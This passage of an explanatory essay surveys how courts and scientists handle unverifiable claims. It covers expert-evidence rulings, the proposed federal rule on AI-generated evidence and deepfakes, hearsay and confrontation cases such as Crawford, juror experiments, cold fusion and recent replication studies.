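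Justice John Paul Stevens raised a version of this objection in *Joiner*. Joiner's experts had weighed all the studies together, and Stevens pointed out that the Environmental Protection Agency assesses risks in the same way. An appeals court accepted a similar argument in *Milward v. Acuity Specialty Products* (2011). Brian Milward, a refrigeration technician, blamed benzene exposure for his leukemia, a type so rare that researchers would have struggled to find enough patients for a conclusive study. A toxicologist drew on benzene's links to related leukemias and on its effects on cells and chromosomes. The trial judge found each line of evidence insufficient and excluded the testimony, but the appeals court held that the judge should have considered the evidence as a whole. Milward still lost in 2016, because the courts excluded the expert who was supposed to link benzene to his own illness.

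A further problem, raised by the evidence scholar Margaret Berger, is that manufacturers have less reason to study their products if plaintiffs lose whenever studies are missing. Yet a manufacturer is usually in a better position to do those studies than the people who use the product. In the persuasion games of the previous section, a listener's disbelief brings out the truth because the speaker has the evidence and could show it. Berger's objection is that courts often disbelieve the side that doesn't have the evidence.

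Defenders of the rule reply that a jury can't reliably discount an impressive expert, and that a company may settle or withdraw a useful product rather than risk a trial. They can also point to the fall in exclusions that Dixon and Gill observed, since parties who know a judge will ask for tests have a reason to bring them.

The reply works well for Bendectin, which researchers had studied in more than 130,000 patients. If the drug had caused many birth defects, somebody should have been able to show it. The reply is much weaker for a rare leukemia, where a true claim might look just as incomplete as a false one. In both cases, the judge has to assess the evidence as a whole. A debate judge who breaks an argument into parts could repeat the trial judge's mistake in *Milward* by requiring each part to be convincing on its own.

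### AI output without an expert

An expert who relies on an AI system must still satisfy Rule 702. The rule doesn't clearly apply if a party offers the output directly or through a witness with no expertise, such as a technician who, in Furman's words, merely "pressed the button" on a facial recognition program. The committee doubted that the ban on hearsay would help, because the remedy for hearsay is to cross-examine the speaker, and "an AI process cannot be cross-examined."

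In May 2025 the committee voted 8–1, with the Justice Department dissenting, to publish a draft Rule 707 for comment, according to *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, an article by the law firm Proskauer. Under the draft, "machine-generated evidence" offered without an expert would have to meet Rule 702's standards if the same conclusion from a person would count as expert testimony. The draft exempted simple scientific instruments.

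Of the 59 written comments on the draft rule received by the February 2026 deadline, 3 supported it as written, 27 supported it with changes and 27 opposed it. The American College of Trial Lawyers, in its *Presentation with Hank D. Fellows Jr. on Proposed FRE 707*, backed the rule as a way to stop parties from using AI to bypass the safeguards that apply to human experts. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a legal advocacy group, argued that the rule would probably encourage unreliable evidence. Several critics feared that a rule for AI evidence offered without an expert would give lawyers a recognized way to avoid using experts. Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, replied that "the status quo already allows this," as quoted in Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*.

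Others thought the rule premature. One witness in the U.S. Courts' *Hearing Schedule and Testimony Packet* (2026) said parties were unlikely to try to offer such evidence without an expert, but the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association told the committee that this was already happening, especially in criminal cases. Many commenters also found the term "machine-generated" too broad, since it might cover faxes and emails.

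The committee revised the draft in May 2026, and it now covers "artificial intelligence" and requires advance notice to the other side. It also creates a presumption that an expert must explain how the system reliably produced the evidence. In exceptional circumstances, a judge could instead rely on other proof, such as convincing validation tests that show a low error rate. The committee chose this over a version that would always have required an expert.

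According to the draft's explanatory note, when nobody can explain a system's results, a judge should usually find that the party offering them has not shown them to be reliable. The party could overcome this by having an expert describe how developers trained the system and by showing, for example through validation studies, that it makes few errors. PCAST had taken much the same approach to human examiners.

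A track record has limits, which the note partly addresses. It tells judges to ask whether the tests resembled the case at hand, whether independent evaluators had access to the system and whether anyone can reproduce the output. Otherwise a party could run a program ten times and present only the answer that best helps its case. The program's error rate in ordinary tests would then be a poor guide to the accuracy of the answer the jury saw. The same caution applies to an AI debater, because it chooses its arguments to win.

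The committee also drafted a rule that divides the burden of proof for *deepfakes*, convincing fabrications made with AI. Someone who claims that a recording is fake would first have to produce enough evidence for a reasonable person to agree. The party offering the recording would then have to show that it is more likely than not authentic. This would prevent lawyers from making their opponents authenticate every video just by calling it fake. But Elizabeth Shapiro of the Justice Department asked how anyone could make the first showing if deepfakes are undetectable. The committee's reporter (the scholar who drafts its proposals) agreed that this was difficult but suggested that circumstances such as the device a file came from could supply the evidence. In a survey of federal trial judges, only 15 of the 931 respondents had encountered a deepfake challenge.

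On May 7, 2026, the committee decided not to publish either draft yet and planned to consult technologists and trial lawyers in the autumn. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that Rule 707 was more than three years from taking effect. *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration*, by the advocacy group Lawyers for Civil Justice, says the purpose of the October symposium is to decide whether the two rules are necessary.

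The U.S. Courts' *Meetings and Hearings of the Rules Committees* lists the autumn meeting for October 15 in Boston and the next for April 14, 2027. The outcome in Boston is unclear, but the headline of an undated Law360 report, *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*, suggests that the AI rulemaking effort has stalled. The law professor Jeffrey Bellin has proposed extending the hearsay rules to AI statements instead, in an article whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026). He notes that no current rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded that the defendant was guilty.

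## Excluding statements whose speaker cannot be questioned

The other side's lawyer can ask an expert witness in court how the method works, but sometimes the person whose word matters most never appears. For example, a shop clerk might tell her manager, "He took the money," and the manager might repeat this at the man's trial. If the prosecution uses the remark to prove that the man took the money, it is *hearsay*, a statement made outside the trial and offered to prove that what it asserts is true. If the prosecution uses it only to explain why the manager called the police, it is not hearsay, because it matters whether or not it is true.

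Lawyers can question the manager, but the manager knows only what the clerk said. As Kovera, Park and Penrod (1992), in *Jurors' Perceptions of Eyewitness and Hearsay Evidence*, explain, the other side then has no way to explore four possible weaknesses in the clerk's account:

- **Perception:** She may have seen the thief only from behind.
- **Memory:** She may have told the manager a week later and mixed up two customers.
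- **Sincerity:** She may have taken the money herself.
- **Ambiguity:** "The money" may have been change that the shop owed the man.

### Why courts exclude hearsay instead of discounting it

A judge could let the jury hear the clerk's remark and decide how much weight to give it. According to Kovera and colleagues, courts exclude such remarks mainly because they fear that jurors cannot judge the credibility of someone they never see. To discount the remark correctly, jurors would have to guess how the clerk would have answered questions that nobody asked her.

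Exclusion also affects what lawyers do before trial. If courts admitted the manager's version, a prosecutor who expected the clerk to do badly under questioning could choose not to call her. Under the hearsay rule, the prosecutor has to bring her to court or do without her account. The rule works like the buyer's skepticism in a persuasion game, and it has the same drawback, because a party whose witness has died cannot produce that witness.

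In theory, the early rule excluded even the statements of the dead. As Sevier (2023), in *Evidence-Based Hearsay*, recounts, courts found that this cost them too much relevant evidence, and American federal law now has nearly thirty exceptions. Most of them rest on some reason to trust the speaker without questioning:

- **Dying declarations.** A court may hear a stabbing victim's last words about the attacker. The traditional reasoning is that people who know they are about to die have no motive to lie.
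- **Business records.** A phone company's records can show which cell tower a suspect's phone connected to. Companies keep such records routinely and depend on them, usually with no particular trial in mind.
- **Statements against interest.** People seldom admit to something that could send them to prison unless it is true.

These reasons mostly concern sincerity and do less to rule out honest mistakes. Sevier cites evidence that dying people often have impaired memory and perception, though he cautions that research on the exceptions is still limited. A person who confesses to a small part in a crime may also falsely accuse someone else to shift the blame for the rest.

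### From reliable statements to questioned witnesses

The Sixth Amendment to the U.S. Constitution also gives criminal defendants the right to be "confronted with the witnesses against" them. Prosecutors and parties to civil cases have no matching right.

The trial of the English explorer Sir Walter Raleigh for treason in 1603 is the classic example of what the right to confront witnesses should prevent. Lord Cobham, his alleged accomplice, had accused him under official questioning and in a letter, and the prosecution read both accusations to the jury. Raleigh argued that Cobham was lying to win the king's mercy and demanded that the judges call him to testify. They refused, and Raleigh was sentenced to death.

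In *Ohio v. Roberts* (1980), the U.S. Supreme Court let judges admit an absent witness's statement against a defendant if they found it reliable, either because it fell within a well-established hearsay exception or because it had other particular signs of trustworthiness. In 2004, the Court abandoned this test for many statements in a case that showed how differently judges could apply it.

Michael Crawford had stabbed a man who had allegedly tried to rape his wife, Sylvia. He claimed self-defense, so it mattered whether the man had reached for a weapon before the stabbing or after it. Sylvia did not testify, because state law generally barred spouses from testifying without each other's consent, but the prosecution played the jury a recording of her police interview. Three courts then assessed the same recording:

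- The trial judge found it reliable, partly because Sylvia had seen the fight and a "neutral" police officer had questioned her.
- An appeals court applied a nine-factor test and found it unreliable. Sylvia had contradicted an earlier statement and admitted shutting her eyes during the stabbing.
- The state's highest court found it reliable after all, because Sylvia and Michael had been similarly vague about whether the victim had a weapon.

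In *Crawford v. Washington* (2004), the Supreme Court overturned a conviction. Justice Antonin Scalia's opinion listed other courts that had found statements reliable for opposite reasons. One trusted a statement because its accusation was detailed, and another because the accusation was "fleeting." One trusted a witness because she was in custody, and another because she was not. Scalia compared skipping cross-examination because testimony is obviously reliable to skipping a jury trial because the defendant is obviously guilty.

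Under *Crawford*, prosecutors may not use a testimonial statement against a defendant unless the speaker testifies, or is unavailable and the defendant had an earlier chance to cross-examine them. The Supreme Court did not fully define "testimonial," but the term covers answers to police interrogation and testimony at earlier hearings. Under later rulings, whether a statement is testimonial depends on its main purpose. Answers to police questions are testimonial if the main purpose is to establish past events for a prosecution, but not if it is to deal with an ongoing emergency. Critics have called this distinction artificial. *The Crawford Debacle* points out that if a "witness" is anyone who saw or knew something, the Sixth Amendment could bar nearly all hearsay against defendants.

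### Laboratory reports

In *Melendez-Diaz v. Massachusetts* (2009), the Supreme Court applied the new rule to forensic evidence. Prosecutors had used signed certificates to prove that a seized powder was cocaine, without calling the analysts who tested it. The state argued that a different rule should apply to "neutral, scientific testing". The Court disagreed, because analysts can make mistakes or cheat, and a defendant might want to ask which tests they ran and whether they knew how to interpret the results. Two years later, in *Bullcoming v. New Mexico*, it held that prosecutors could not present one analyst's certificate through a colleague who had not done the test.

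In *Smith v. Arizona* (2024), the Supreme Court considered a way around these decisions. Police had found Jason Smith in a shed with what looked like a large quantity of drugs. Elizabeth Rast, an analyst at the state laboratory, tested the items but left her job before the trial for unexplained reasons. The prosecution replaced her with Greggory Longoni, who had no connection to the case. He read her notes, described her tests to the jury and gave what he called his independent opinion, which matched hers on every item. When the prosecutor asked whether Rast had checked her equipment for contamination, he answered, "According to the notes, yes."

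The Arizona courts had allowed this, reasoning that Rast's notes only explained Longoni's opinion and did not have to be true. The Supreme Court rejected this argument because Longoni's opinion would have been worthless if Rast had invented her results. When an expert repeats an absent analyst's statements, and those statements support the expert's opinion only if they are true, prosecutors are using them as evidence of their truth. Longoni could still have described the laboratory's usual procedures, which he knew firsthand. The justices sent the case back to Arizona without deciding whether Rast's notes were testimonial.

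An Arizona court had also noted that Smith could have called Rast himself. The Supreme Court quickly rejected this argument because *Melendez-Diaz* had already given the prosecution the burden of producing its own witnesses. The confrontation right is therefore the reverse of the cat-or-dog game, where unanswered claims stand. A defendant can keep an untested accusation out of evidence without showing that anything is wrong with it.

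### Judging reliability or requiring a procedure

When a speaker is absent, a judge can estimate how likely the statement is to be true, as in *Roberts*, or insist on a procedure that gives the other side a chance to expose a falsehood, as in *Crawford*.

Estimating reliability lets courts admit true statements that a strict procedure would exclude, but the estimate can be wrong in ways that only questioning would reveal. For example, the trial judge assumed that a neutral officer had no effect on Sylvia Crawford's story, but the police had told her that her release depended on how the investigation went. Weighing nine factors also gives judges a great deal of freedom, and Scalia worried about how they would use it in politically charged trials like Raleigh's.

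A procedural rule is easier to apply consistently, but it can exclude a statement that everyone believes, and jurors may still miss a lie when they hear the speaker questioned. The error rates that PCAST wanted can show how often analysts in general misidentify drugs, while questioning Rast might have shown whether she ran these particular tests at all. A court that wants to guard against both problems needs error-rate studies as well as questioning.

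Sevier notes that the hearsay rule covers only people's statements, so it does not apply to the output of machines, including AI systems. Yet an AI debater can in some ways be easier to question than an absent witness, because its developers can save a copy and question the copy.

### What happened to domestic violence cases

Requiring cross-examination does the most harm to cases where the main witness often will not testify. In *Prosecuting Batterers After Crawford*, Lininger (2005) cites an estimate that about 80 percent of domestic violence victims decline to help the prosecution. They may fear retaliation, depend on the abuser for money or worry about losing their children. Before *Crawford*, prosecutors could often go ahead by using what a victim had told the police.

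In a Minnesota case, a man was accused of choking his former girlfriend unconscious. Her six-year-old daughter had described the attack to a child protection worker on videotape. The trial court admitted the tape, but an appeals court reversed the conviction because the girl had not been available for cross-examination.

Between October 2004 and January 2005, researchers at the University of Oregon surveyed prosecutors' offices in 64 counties of California, Oregon and Washington, where about 90 percent of those states' people lived. Lininger reports that 63 percent of respondents said the ruling had significantly impeded domestic violence prosecutions, and 76 percent said they were more likely to drop charges when a victim was unavailable or refused to cooperate. Sixty-five percent thought that battered women in their area had become less safe.

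The survey collected opinions from only one side of the cases, within a year of the ruling, and did not count convictions or assaults. But the differences between states make the answers hard to dismiss as mere complaint. In Oregon, 89 percent of offices had relied on testimonial hearsay in most of their domestic violence prosecutions, and 89 percent said the ruling had impeded them. In Washington, the figures were 36 and 41 percent. The survey came before the Supreme Court exempted statements made to deal with an emergency, so some of the damage may have been temporary.

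Prosecutors also adapted, with 80 percent of offices saying they had become more likely to call victims as witnesses. Lininger, who found the ruling's reasoning hard to refute, wanted states to hold more hearings and depositions where defendants could question victims soon after the crime. Prosecutors could then use that testimony if a victim later became unavailable. At the time, only 29 percent of offices said such questioning took place in most of their cases. Gretta Gardner, a former Baltimore prosecutor quoted in Aequitas' *We Prosecute Murder Without the Victim's Help. Why Not Domestic Violence?*, thought the ruling had also given prosecutors "an excuse" to avoid difficult cases.

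A rule that excludes the statements of absent witnesses also gives defendants a reason to keep witnesses away. In a Milwaukee study that Lininger cites, 55 percent of domestic violence defendants contacted the victim before trial and tried to influence her testimony or stop her from giving it. A defendant whose wrongdoing keeps a witness from testifying can lose the right to confront that witness, but the prosecution has to argue that this happened. In one California case, the victim said the defendant had threatened to retaliate against her, but the government failed to make this argument in time.

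### Whether jurors discount hearsay by themselves

If jurors already treat hearsay with suitable caution, there is less reason to keep it from them. Sevier tested whether they do, using online volunteers who read summaries of fictional trials. In the first experiment, with 156 usable participants, an employee who had seen a theft at a convenience store either testified or had the story passed on by other people. In the second, with 118, a customer had seen the theft and called the emergency line. Participants rated the strength of the eyewitness evidence on a seven-point scale.

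| How jurors received the account | Average rating |
|---|---|
| **First experiment** | |
| Eyewitness testified | 4.09 |
| Passed on once | 3.23 |
| Passed on twice | 2.88 |
| Passed on three times | 2.15 |
| **Second experiment** | |
| Eyewitness testified | 5.51 |
| Eyewitness had died, so the call operator testified | 4.69 |
| Prosecutor kept a weak eyewitness away, so the call operator testified | 3.83 |

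Participants in the second experiment reasoned much like the buyers in a persuasion game. They were more suspicious of a prosecutor who could have produced the witness than of one who could not.

Since the trials were fictional, nobody can say whether these discounts were the right size. Kovera and colleagues came closer to testing that. They showed three graduate students a film of a lawyer meeting his client and later recorded their accounts of it. Six more students watched those recordings and, a day or a week later, repeated what they had heard. Then 162 undergraduates acted as jurors at a hearing about the lawyer's conduct. All of them saw an eyewitness, and 130 also saw a hearsay witness.

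The jurors trusted hearsay less than eyewitness testimony. They gave higher ratings to hearsay witnesses who testified after a day than to those who testified after a week, and the earlier witnesses had recalled much more of the film correctly. The jurors did not make this distinction among eyewitnesses, and they rated the best, who recalled 30 items correctly, about as accurate as the worst, who recalled only 11. This weakens the case for singling out hearsay, since courts routinely let jurors hear eyewitnesses.

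Still, only six hearsay witnesses took part, and none had a reason to lie. The experiment therefore shows more about whether jurors notice a poor memory than about whether they would have recognized Lord Cobham's deceit. Jurors may also be too skeptical. In an earlier study that Kovera and colleagues describe, adding hearsay to circumstantial evidence made no significant difference to the conviction rate, and the researchers suspected that jurors had undervalued the hearsay. Their reactions may also depend on the subject of the case. In *The believability of hearsay testimony in a child sexual assault trial*, mock jurors found hearsay believable when an adult testified in place of the child.

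### Whether to abolish the rule

Critics of the hearsay rule argue that it excludes useful information to protect jurors from a mistake they seldom make. Jurors already hear biased character witnesses and experts who contradict each other. A witness with an obvious grudge may testify, and the jury will discount the testimony, but an absent person's statement is excluded even if that person had no grudge. Some critics would abolish the rule, while others would admit hearsay in civil cases if the other side gets advance notice, or whenever a judge finds it trustworthy.

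England has largely taken the first of these routes in civil cases. Under the Civil Evidence Act 1995, a court cannot exclude evidence because it is hearsay. A party that plans to use hearsay should notify the other side, which can ask the court for permission to call and question the original speaker. The court decides how much weight to give the statement by considering whether the party could reasonably have produced the speaker, how soon after the events the statement was made, and whether anyone involved had a motive to misrepresent the facts. A judge without a jury decides most English civil cases, so the concern that jurors will believe hearsay too readily seldom applies.

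That approach is harder to extend to American criminal trials. Jurors who discount an accusation may still convict on it, even though the defendant never had a chance to question the accuser. A witness could also invent the conversation, and the defendant would find that hard to disprove without the supposed speaker.

Many people see the lack of questioning as unfair, whatever its effect on the accuracy of the verdict. In another of Sevier's experiments, the 122 participants included in the analysis read about a treason trial modeled on Raleigh's. When the accuser testified, 52.5 percent were dissatisfied with the trial. When the prosecution read out the accuser's confession instead, 90.2 percent were dissatisfied, and about two thirds of those attributed it mainly to unfairness rather than doubts about accuracy. Kovera and colleagues found no such drop in satisfaction when jurors heard good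 hearsay, but their jurors always saw an eyewitness as well, so the hearsay was not the whole case.

Sevier would therefore exclude hearsay that accuses a party of wrongdoing and usually admit the rest. In a pilot study, 124 participants thought a murder trial was much less fair when a witness repeated an absent man's accusation than when a phone company employee presented location records that the employee had not prepared. The proposal leaves open what a court should do when the accuser is dead, as in a murder trial where the victim made the accusation.

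## Withholding credit from results that nobody has reproduced

Scientists test a finding mainly by trying to reproduce it, whereas courts test a witness's word by questioning the witness. Under a widely shared norm, a surprising result earns little credit until other researchers have reproduced it, even if the first team did everything right. Journals can decline to publish an unreproduced result, funding agencies can decline to pay for more work on it, and rival laboratories can repeat the experiment and report that they failed to get the same result, although nobody enforces the norm the way a judge enforces the hearsay rule.

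The norm worked well for the discovery that bacteria cause stomach ulcers. Doctors had blamed ulcers on stress and spicy food, and thought the stomach was too acidic for bacteria. When Barry Marshall and Robin Warren sent their evidence to the medical journal *The Lancet* in 1984, the editors wanted to publish it but couldn't find a reviewer who believed it. *Replicability of Experiment* (Norton, 2015) recounts that a colleague named Skirrow then had the work repeated in his laboratory and told the journal, which soon published the paper unaltered. By 1987, laboratories around the world had found the same bacterium, and in 2005 Marshall and Warren won a Nobel Prize.

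### Cold fusion

On March 23, 1989, the chemists Stanley Pons and Martin Fleischmann announced at a press conference in Utah that they had achieved nuclear fusion at room temperature. Fusion normally requires temperatures of millions of degrees. They had passed a current between palladium and platinum electrodes in a jar of heavy water, which contains deuterium, a form of hydrogen whose nuclei can fuse. They claimed that the 1 watt they put in produced about 4 watts.

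Scientists around the world rushed to repeat the experiment with few details. According to Physics Today's *Fusion in a Flask*, some estimated the size of the cell from newspaper photographs, and a group at Caltech guessed one of the ingredients wrong. When the editor of *Nature* asked Pons and Fleischmann for more information about a paper they had submitted, they replied that they were too busy and withdrew the paper.

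Within weeks, several universities announced that they had confirmed parts of the claim. Labinger and Weininger's *Controversy in Chemistry* describes how some of these groups soon found faults in their experiments and retracted their results, and how other scientists showed that the gamma rays Pons and Fleischmann had reported were an artifact. Many more laboratories found nothing. Researchers at Sandia National Laboratories ran cells for up to 45 days without detecting heat, tritium or neutrons, according to a June 1989 summary for the Energy Research Advisory Board. They did record some unexpected neutron signals that proved to be false positives, which a less careful group might have announced as a confirmation.

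The Energy Research Advisory Board, which advised the US Department of Energy, set up a panel to assess the evidence for cold fusion. The panel's report, *Cold Fusion Research* (1989), put particular weight on the lack of fusion products. When two deuterium nuclei fuse, they release heat and produce helium or tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen. A cell that produced 1 watt of heat in this way would make about a trillion of these atoms every second, and about half of the reactions would release a neutron. Pons and Fleischmann had reported a billion times fewer neutrons than their heat required. The fusion products did not match the heat in any other experiment either.

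The heat itself was also doubtful. Greco (2021), in *Review of 1989 and 2004 DOE Reports*, notes that 13 of 18 experiments in the 1989 review found no excess heat, and most positive results came from open cells. The current splits some of the heavy water into deuterium and oxygen gas, which carry energy out of an open cell. Researchers therefore expected the heat output to be about 1.5 watts per ampere of current below the electrical input. If a tenth of the gas recombined inside the cell, it would release about 0.15 watts per ampere, which would look like excess heat.

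By then, American laboratories had spent tens of millions of dollars investigating cold fusion. The panel recommended against special funding for it but supported modest spending on careful experiments, preferably ones that used closed cells and measured heat and fusion products in the same cell. The University of Utah had hoped for at least $25 million from Congress. Instead, the state of Utah paid for a cold fusion institute, which closed in 1991.

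In late 2003, a group of scientists asked the government to review cold fusion again. The Department of Energy's *Report of the Review of Low Energy Nuclear Reactions* (2004) summarizes the opinions of 18 reviewers. They split about evenly on whether the cells produced excess power, but most, including some who accepted the excess power, said the effects were not repeatable. Proponents now argued that the reaction made mostly helium and passed its energy to the metal as heat. But they had found helium in only 5 of 16 cells that seemed to produce excess heat, usually at levels so low that air leaking into the apparatus might have explained it. Two thirds of the reviewers who commented on the evidence for nuclear reactions found it inconclusive, and only one was fully convinced. None recommended a dedicated federal program, though nearly all thought agencies should consider individual proposals.

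Google later funded a search for cold fusion by several laboratories, whose members wondered whether scientists had given up on it too early. Their first report in *Nature*, *Revisiting the cold case of cold fusion* (2019), found no evidence of it. The researchers did not rule it out, because earlier experimenters had reported heat only when they packed palladium with hydrogen beyond a certain threshold. The team's leader, Curtis Berlinguette, explains in Discover's *What Is Cold Fusion* that those conditions are hard to hold steady long enough to make reliable measurements.

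In 2025 Berlinguette's team bombarded palladium with deuterium ions and reported that packing extra deuterium into the metal raised the rate of fusion by about 15 percent. Ball, in *Has the case for fusion gone cold*, saw this as a vindication of the team, which had argued that hydrogen in palladium was worth studying even if cold fusion was not real. The result did not vindicate Pons and Fleischmann, because the ions had far more energy than atoms have at room temperature, and the device used vastly more power than the fusion released.

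### Failed replications or conflict with theory?

The 1989 panel acknowledged that failed replications could not settle the matter. Even the strongest supporters said that the effect came and went for unknown reasons, so they could dismiss any failure as a run in which it had not appeared. *Low energy nuclear reaction research at the naval research laboratory* (2013) reports that excess heat sometimes appeared in electrochemical cells, but with a reproducibility below 6 percent. If a real effect appeared in 6 percent of runs, a laboratory would have a 29 percent chance of seeing nothing in 20 runs, and would need 49 runs to have a 95 percent chance of seeing the effect at least once. But a measuring error that occurred in 6 percent of runs would produce the same pattern.

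The sociologist Harry Collins calls a more general version of this problem the *experimenter's regress*. If scientists look for a new effect and find nothing, the effect may not exist or their experiment may be poor. The obvious test of the experiment, whether it detects the effect, assumes that the effect exists.

Collins studied the physicist Joseph Weber, who claimed around 1970 to have detected gravitational waves. According to Cardiff University's summary of Collins's work, other physicists' negative results were ambiguous, and the dispute ended around 1975 because some of them interpreted those results forcefully. Richard Garwin, who later sat on the cold fusion panel, was the first to do so in print. The judge of an AI debate faces a similar ambiguity when a debater finds no flaw in an argument, because the argument may be sound or the debater may have missed a flaw.

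Theory can help scientists choose between conflicting results. Norton argues that no general rule about replication explains how scientists treated cold fusion, because some laboratories reported success. Skeptics discounted those reports because they had strong reasons to think the effect was impossible. Norton would likewise reject a well-run trial that found a homeopathic remedy effective, because the remedy contains no active ingredient.

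The number of confirmations a claim needs depends on how plausible it is under established theory. Suppose that a laboratory is ten times as likely to confirm a real effect as a false one. If scientists initially give the effect an even chance of being real, one confirmation raises that to 91 percent. If established physics puts the odds at a million to one against, they need seven confirmations to reach the same level. The seven must also be independent, because if every laboratory overlooks the same recombining gas, the seventh confirmation adds little to the first.

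Replication can also overturn the theory that made people doubt a result, as it did with stomach bacteria. *Replication is an epistemic principle in material theory of induction*, a 2025 reply to Norton, makes the related point that scientists use replication to decide which background facts they can rely on. Cold fusion conflicted with much better established theory than the ulcer discovery did, so skeptics demanded more evidence. Its supporters couldn't provide it because they never found an experiment that other laboratories could repeat dependably. The missing fusion products probably mattered even more, because they counted against the claim even when a cell seemed to produce heat.

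Collins said in a 2021 interview, quoted by the cold fusion advocate Jed Rothwell, that failed replications had not been enough to debunk the claim. Scientists also had to agree that Pons and Fleischmann were the wrong kind of scientists to be doing the work. The philosopher Huw Price, quoted in Why Evolution Is True's *Cold fusion back in the spotlight (courtesy of Templeton)* (2015), described a "reputation trap" in which scientists ignore new results because the early replications failed. He suggested a prize for the first reliable replication. His objection has some merit, since most scientists stopped reading cold fusion papers in the early 1990s. But the 2004 review and the Google project examined the claim seriously again, and neither produced a repeatable experiment.

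### How rarely anyone checks ordinary results

Many laboratories tried to reproduce cold fusion because it promised cheap energy and required only simple equipment. Most findings don't get that kind of attention. Journals usually publish a paper once its reviewers find it convincing, without asking anyone to repeat the work, and other researchers may rely on it for years.

The Reproducibility Project: Psychology, which the Open Science Collaboration published in 2015, showed how risky it was to credit results that nobody had reproduced. About 270 researchers repeated 100 studies that three leading journals had published in 2008. Of the 97 original studies that had found a statistically significant effect, only 35 did so again. On average, the effects in the repeated studies were about half as large as in the originals.

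The Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology, which finished in 2021, planned to repeat 193 experiments from 53 prominent papers. None of the papers described its experiments fully enough for another laboratory to repeat them without asking for more information, and for about a third of the experiments, the original researchers gave no useful help or did not reply. The project completed 50 experiments from 23 papers. Where the original experiments had found an effect, the typical new effect was 85 percent smaller. The Brazilian Reproducibility Initiative repeated several dozen biomedical experiments and reported in 2025 that 15 to 45 percent of the replications had succeeded, depending on the definition of success.

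These projects all collected new data, but some checks are less demanding. Suppose economists report that smaller classes raise test scores. Other researchers could rerun the analysis on the same data to see whether the economists reported their numbers correctly. They could analyze the data in another reasonable way to see whether the conclusion depends on the method. Or they could study different students to see whether the finding holds elsewhere. WesternU's *Can Published Findings Be Reproduced* calls these tests of reproducibility, robustness and replicability. The first two are impossible if the economists won't share their data.

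Three large studies published in *Nature* in April 2026 show how published research fares on each check. *Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioural sciences* (Miske, Abatayo and colleagues, 2026) sampled 600 papers from 2009 to 2018, looked for their data and reran the analyses where possible. *Reproducibility and Robustness of Economics and Political Science Research* (Brodeur and 375 coauthors, 2026) reanalyzed 110 articles from leading journals that require authors to share data and code. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) tested claims from 164 papers using data the original studies had not used.

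| Check | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Did the authors make their data available? | Yes for 24% of 600 papers | Miske and colleagues |
| Did the same analysis of the same data give the same numbers? | Exactly for 54% of 143 papers, at least approximately for 74% | Miske and colleagues |
| Did other analyses of the same data support the finding? | Yes for 72% of statistically significant estimates | Brodeur |
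| Did different data support the finding? | Yes for 49% of 164 papers | *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* |

The replication studies were usually large enough to detect an effect of the original size, so bad luck explains few of the failures. But the typical effect shrank from a correlation of 0.25 to 0.10, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The success rate also depends heavily on how success is defined, ranging from 29 to 75 percent across 13 measures.

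A well-designed replication can fail even when the original claim was true. If a 2009 study asked Americans for their reactions to President Obama, researchers who repeat it today must decide whether to ask about Obama, the current president or the leader of the participants' own country. If their result differs, the original researchers can say that the replication tested something else, much as supporters of cold fusion could say that a failed experiment had used the wrong palladium.

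Still, if replication is even a rough guide to truth, a typical published claim in these fields was about as likely to be false as true. A reader who thought accepting a false claim was as bad as rejecting a true one would have had little reason to accept it without further evidence.

### Requiring researchers to share their data

Since January 2023, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest public funder of medical research, has required applicants to submit a plan for managing and sharing their data. Researchers must follow the approved plan and must normally share the data by the time they publish their results or their grant ends, whichever comes first. They can limit sharing for legal or ethical reasons, such as protecting patients' privacy.

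The proportion of journals in Miske and colleagues' sample that required authors to share data rose from 27 percent in 2018 to 52 percent in 2025, according to WesternU. The American Economic Association has a data editor whose team checks authors' data and code before the association's journals publish their papers.

Researchers share more data in fields with stricter rules. Miske and colleagues obtained data for about 54 percent of political science papers and 39 percent of economics papers, but only 3 percent of education papers. Analysts exactly reproduced 77 percent of papers when authors had shared both data and code, but about 11 percent when they had to reconstruct the data from an original source such as a census. Some of that difference may be because careful researchers are more willing to share, but it is also hard to reconstruct someone else's work from a short description.

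A promise to share data is worth much less than the data because researchers often don't keep it. *Many researchers were not compliant with their published data sharing statement* (Gabelica, Bojčić and Puljak, 2022) examined 1,792 biomedical papers whose authors had said they would provide data on request. Only 122 authors, or about 7 percent, did so when asked. In 2011, the journal *Science* began requiring authors to supply data and code on request. *An empirical analysis of journal policy effectiveness for computational reproducibility* (Stodden, Seiler and Ma, 2018) tested this policy on 204 papers and obtained materials for 44 percent of them.

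Refusing credit to every paper without available data would have meant rejecting about three quarters of the literature from 2009 to 2018, much of it true. Missing data was also weak evidence that a finding was false, because so many honest researchers shared nothing. They resembled the managers in Dye's model who had no forecast to publish, except that most had the data and faced no penalty for keeping it. As more journals require sharing, researchers with sound results have less reason to withhold data, so withholding it becomes more suspicious.

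### Results that cannot be repeated

Some true results are impossible or impractical to repeat. Norton's account of replication suggests another way for scientists to check them. Repeating an experiment with different people and equipment rules out errors caused by a particular person or instrument, and other evidence that rules out those errors can serve the same purpose.

Astronomers could not repeat the explosion of a nearby star that they saw in 1987, but Physics Today notes that detectors in several countries had picked up neutrinos, particles that pass through almost everything. Detectors in Japan, the United States and the Soviet Union recorded about two dozen of them at nearly the same time, which a fault in one machine could not explain. A detector under Mont Blanc recorded a separate burst almost five hours earlier, but the others recorded no matching burst, and most physicists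 doubt that it came from the star.

Physicists eventually detected gravitational waves in a similar way. In 2015, two American observatories about 3,000 kilometers apart recorded the same signal within 7 milliseconds of each other. The waves came from a single collision of two black holes, but the observatories have since recorded many others.

An experiment can also be too expensive to build twice. Physicists announced the discovery of the Higgs boson in 2012 using evidence that only the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva that cost billions of dollars, could produce. Two teams, each with thousands of physicists, had built detectors of different designs there, and each team found the particle in its own data. Using two teams protects against a mistake in one detector or one team's analysis, but not against a mistake that both teams share, such as a wrong assumption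 about the collisions.

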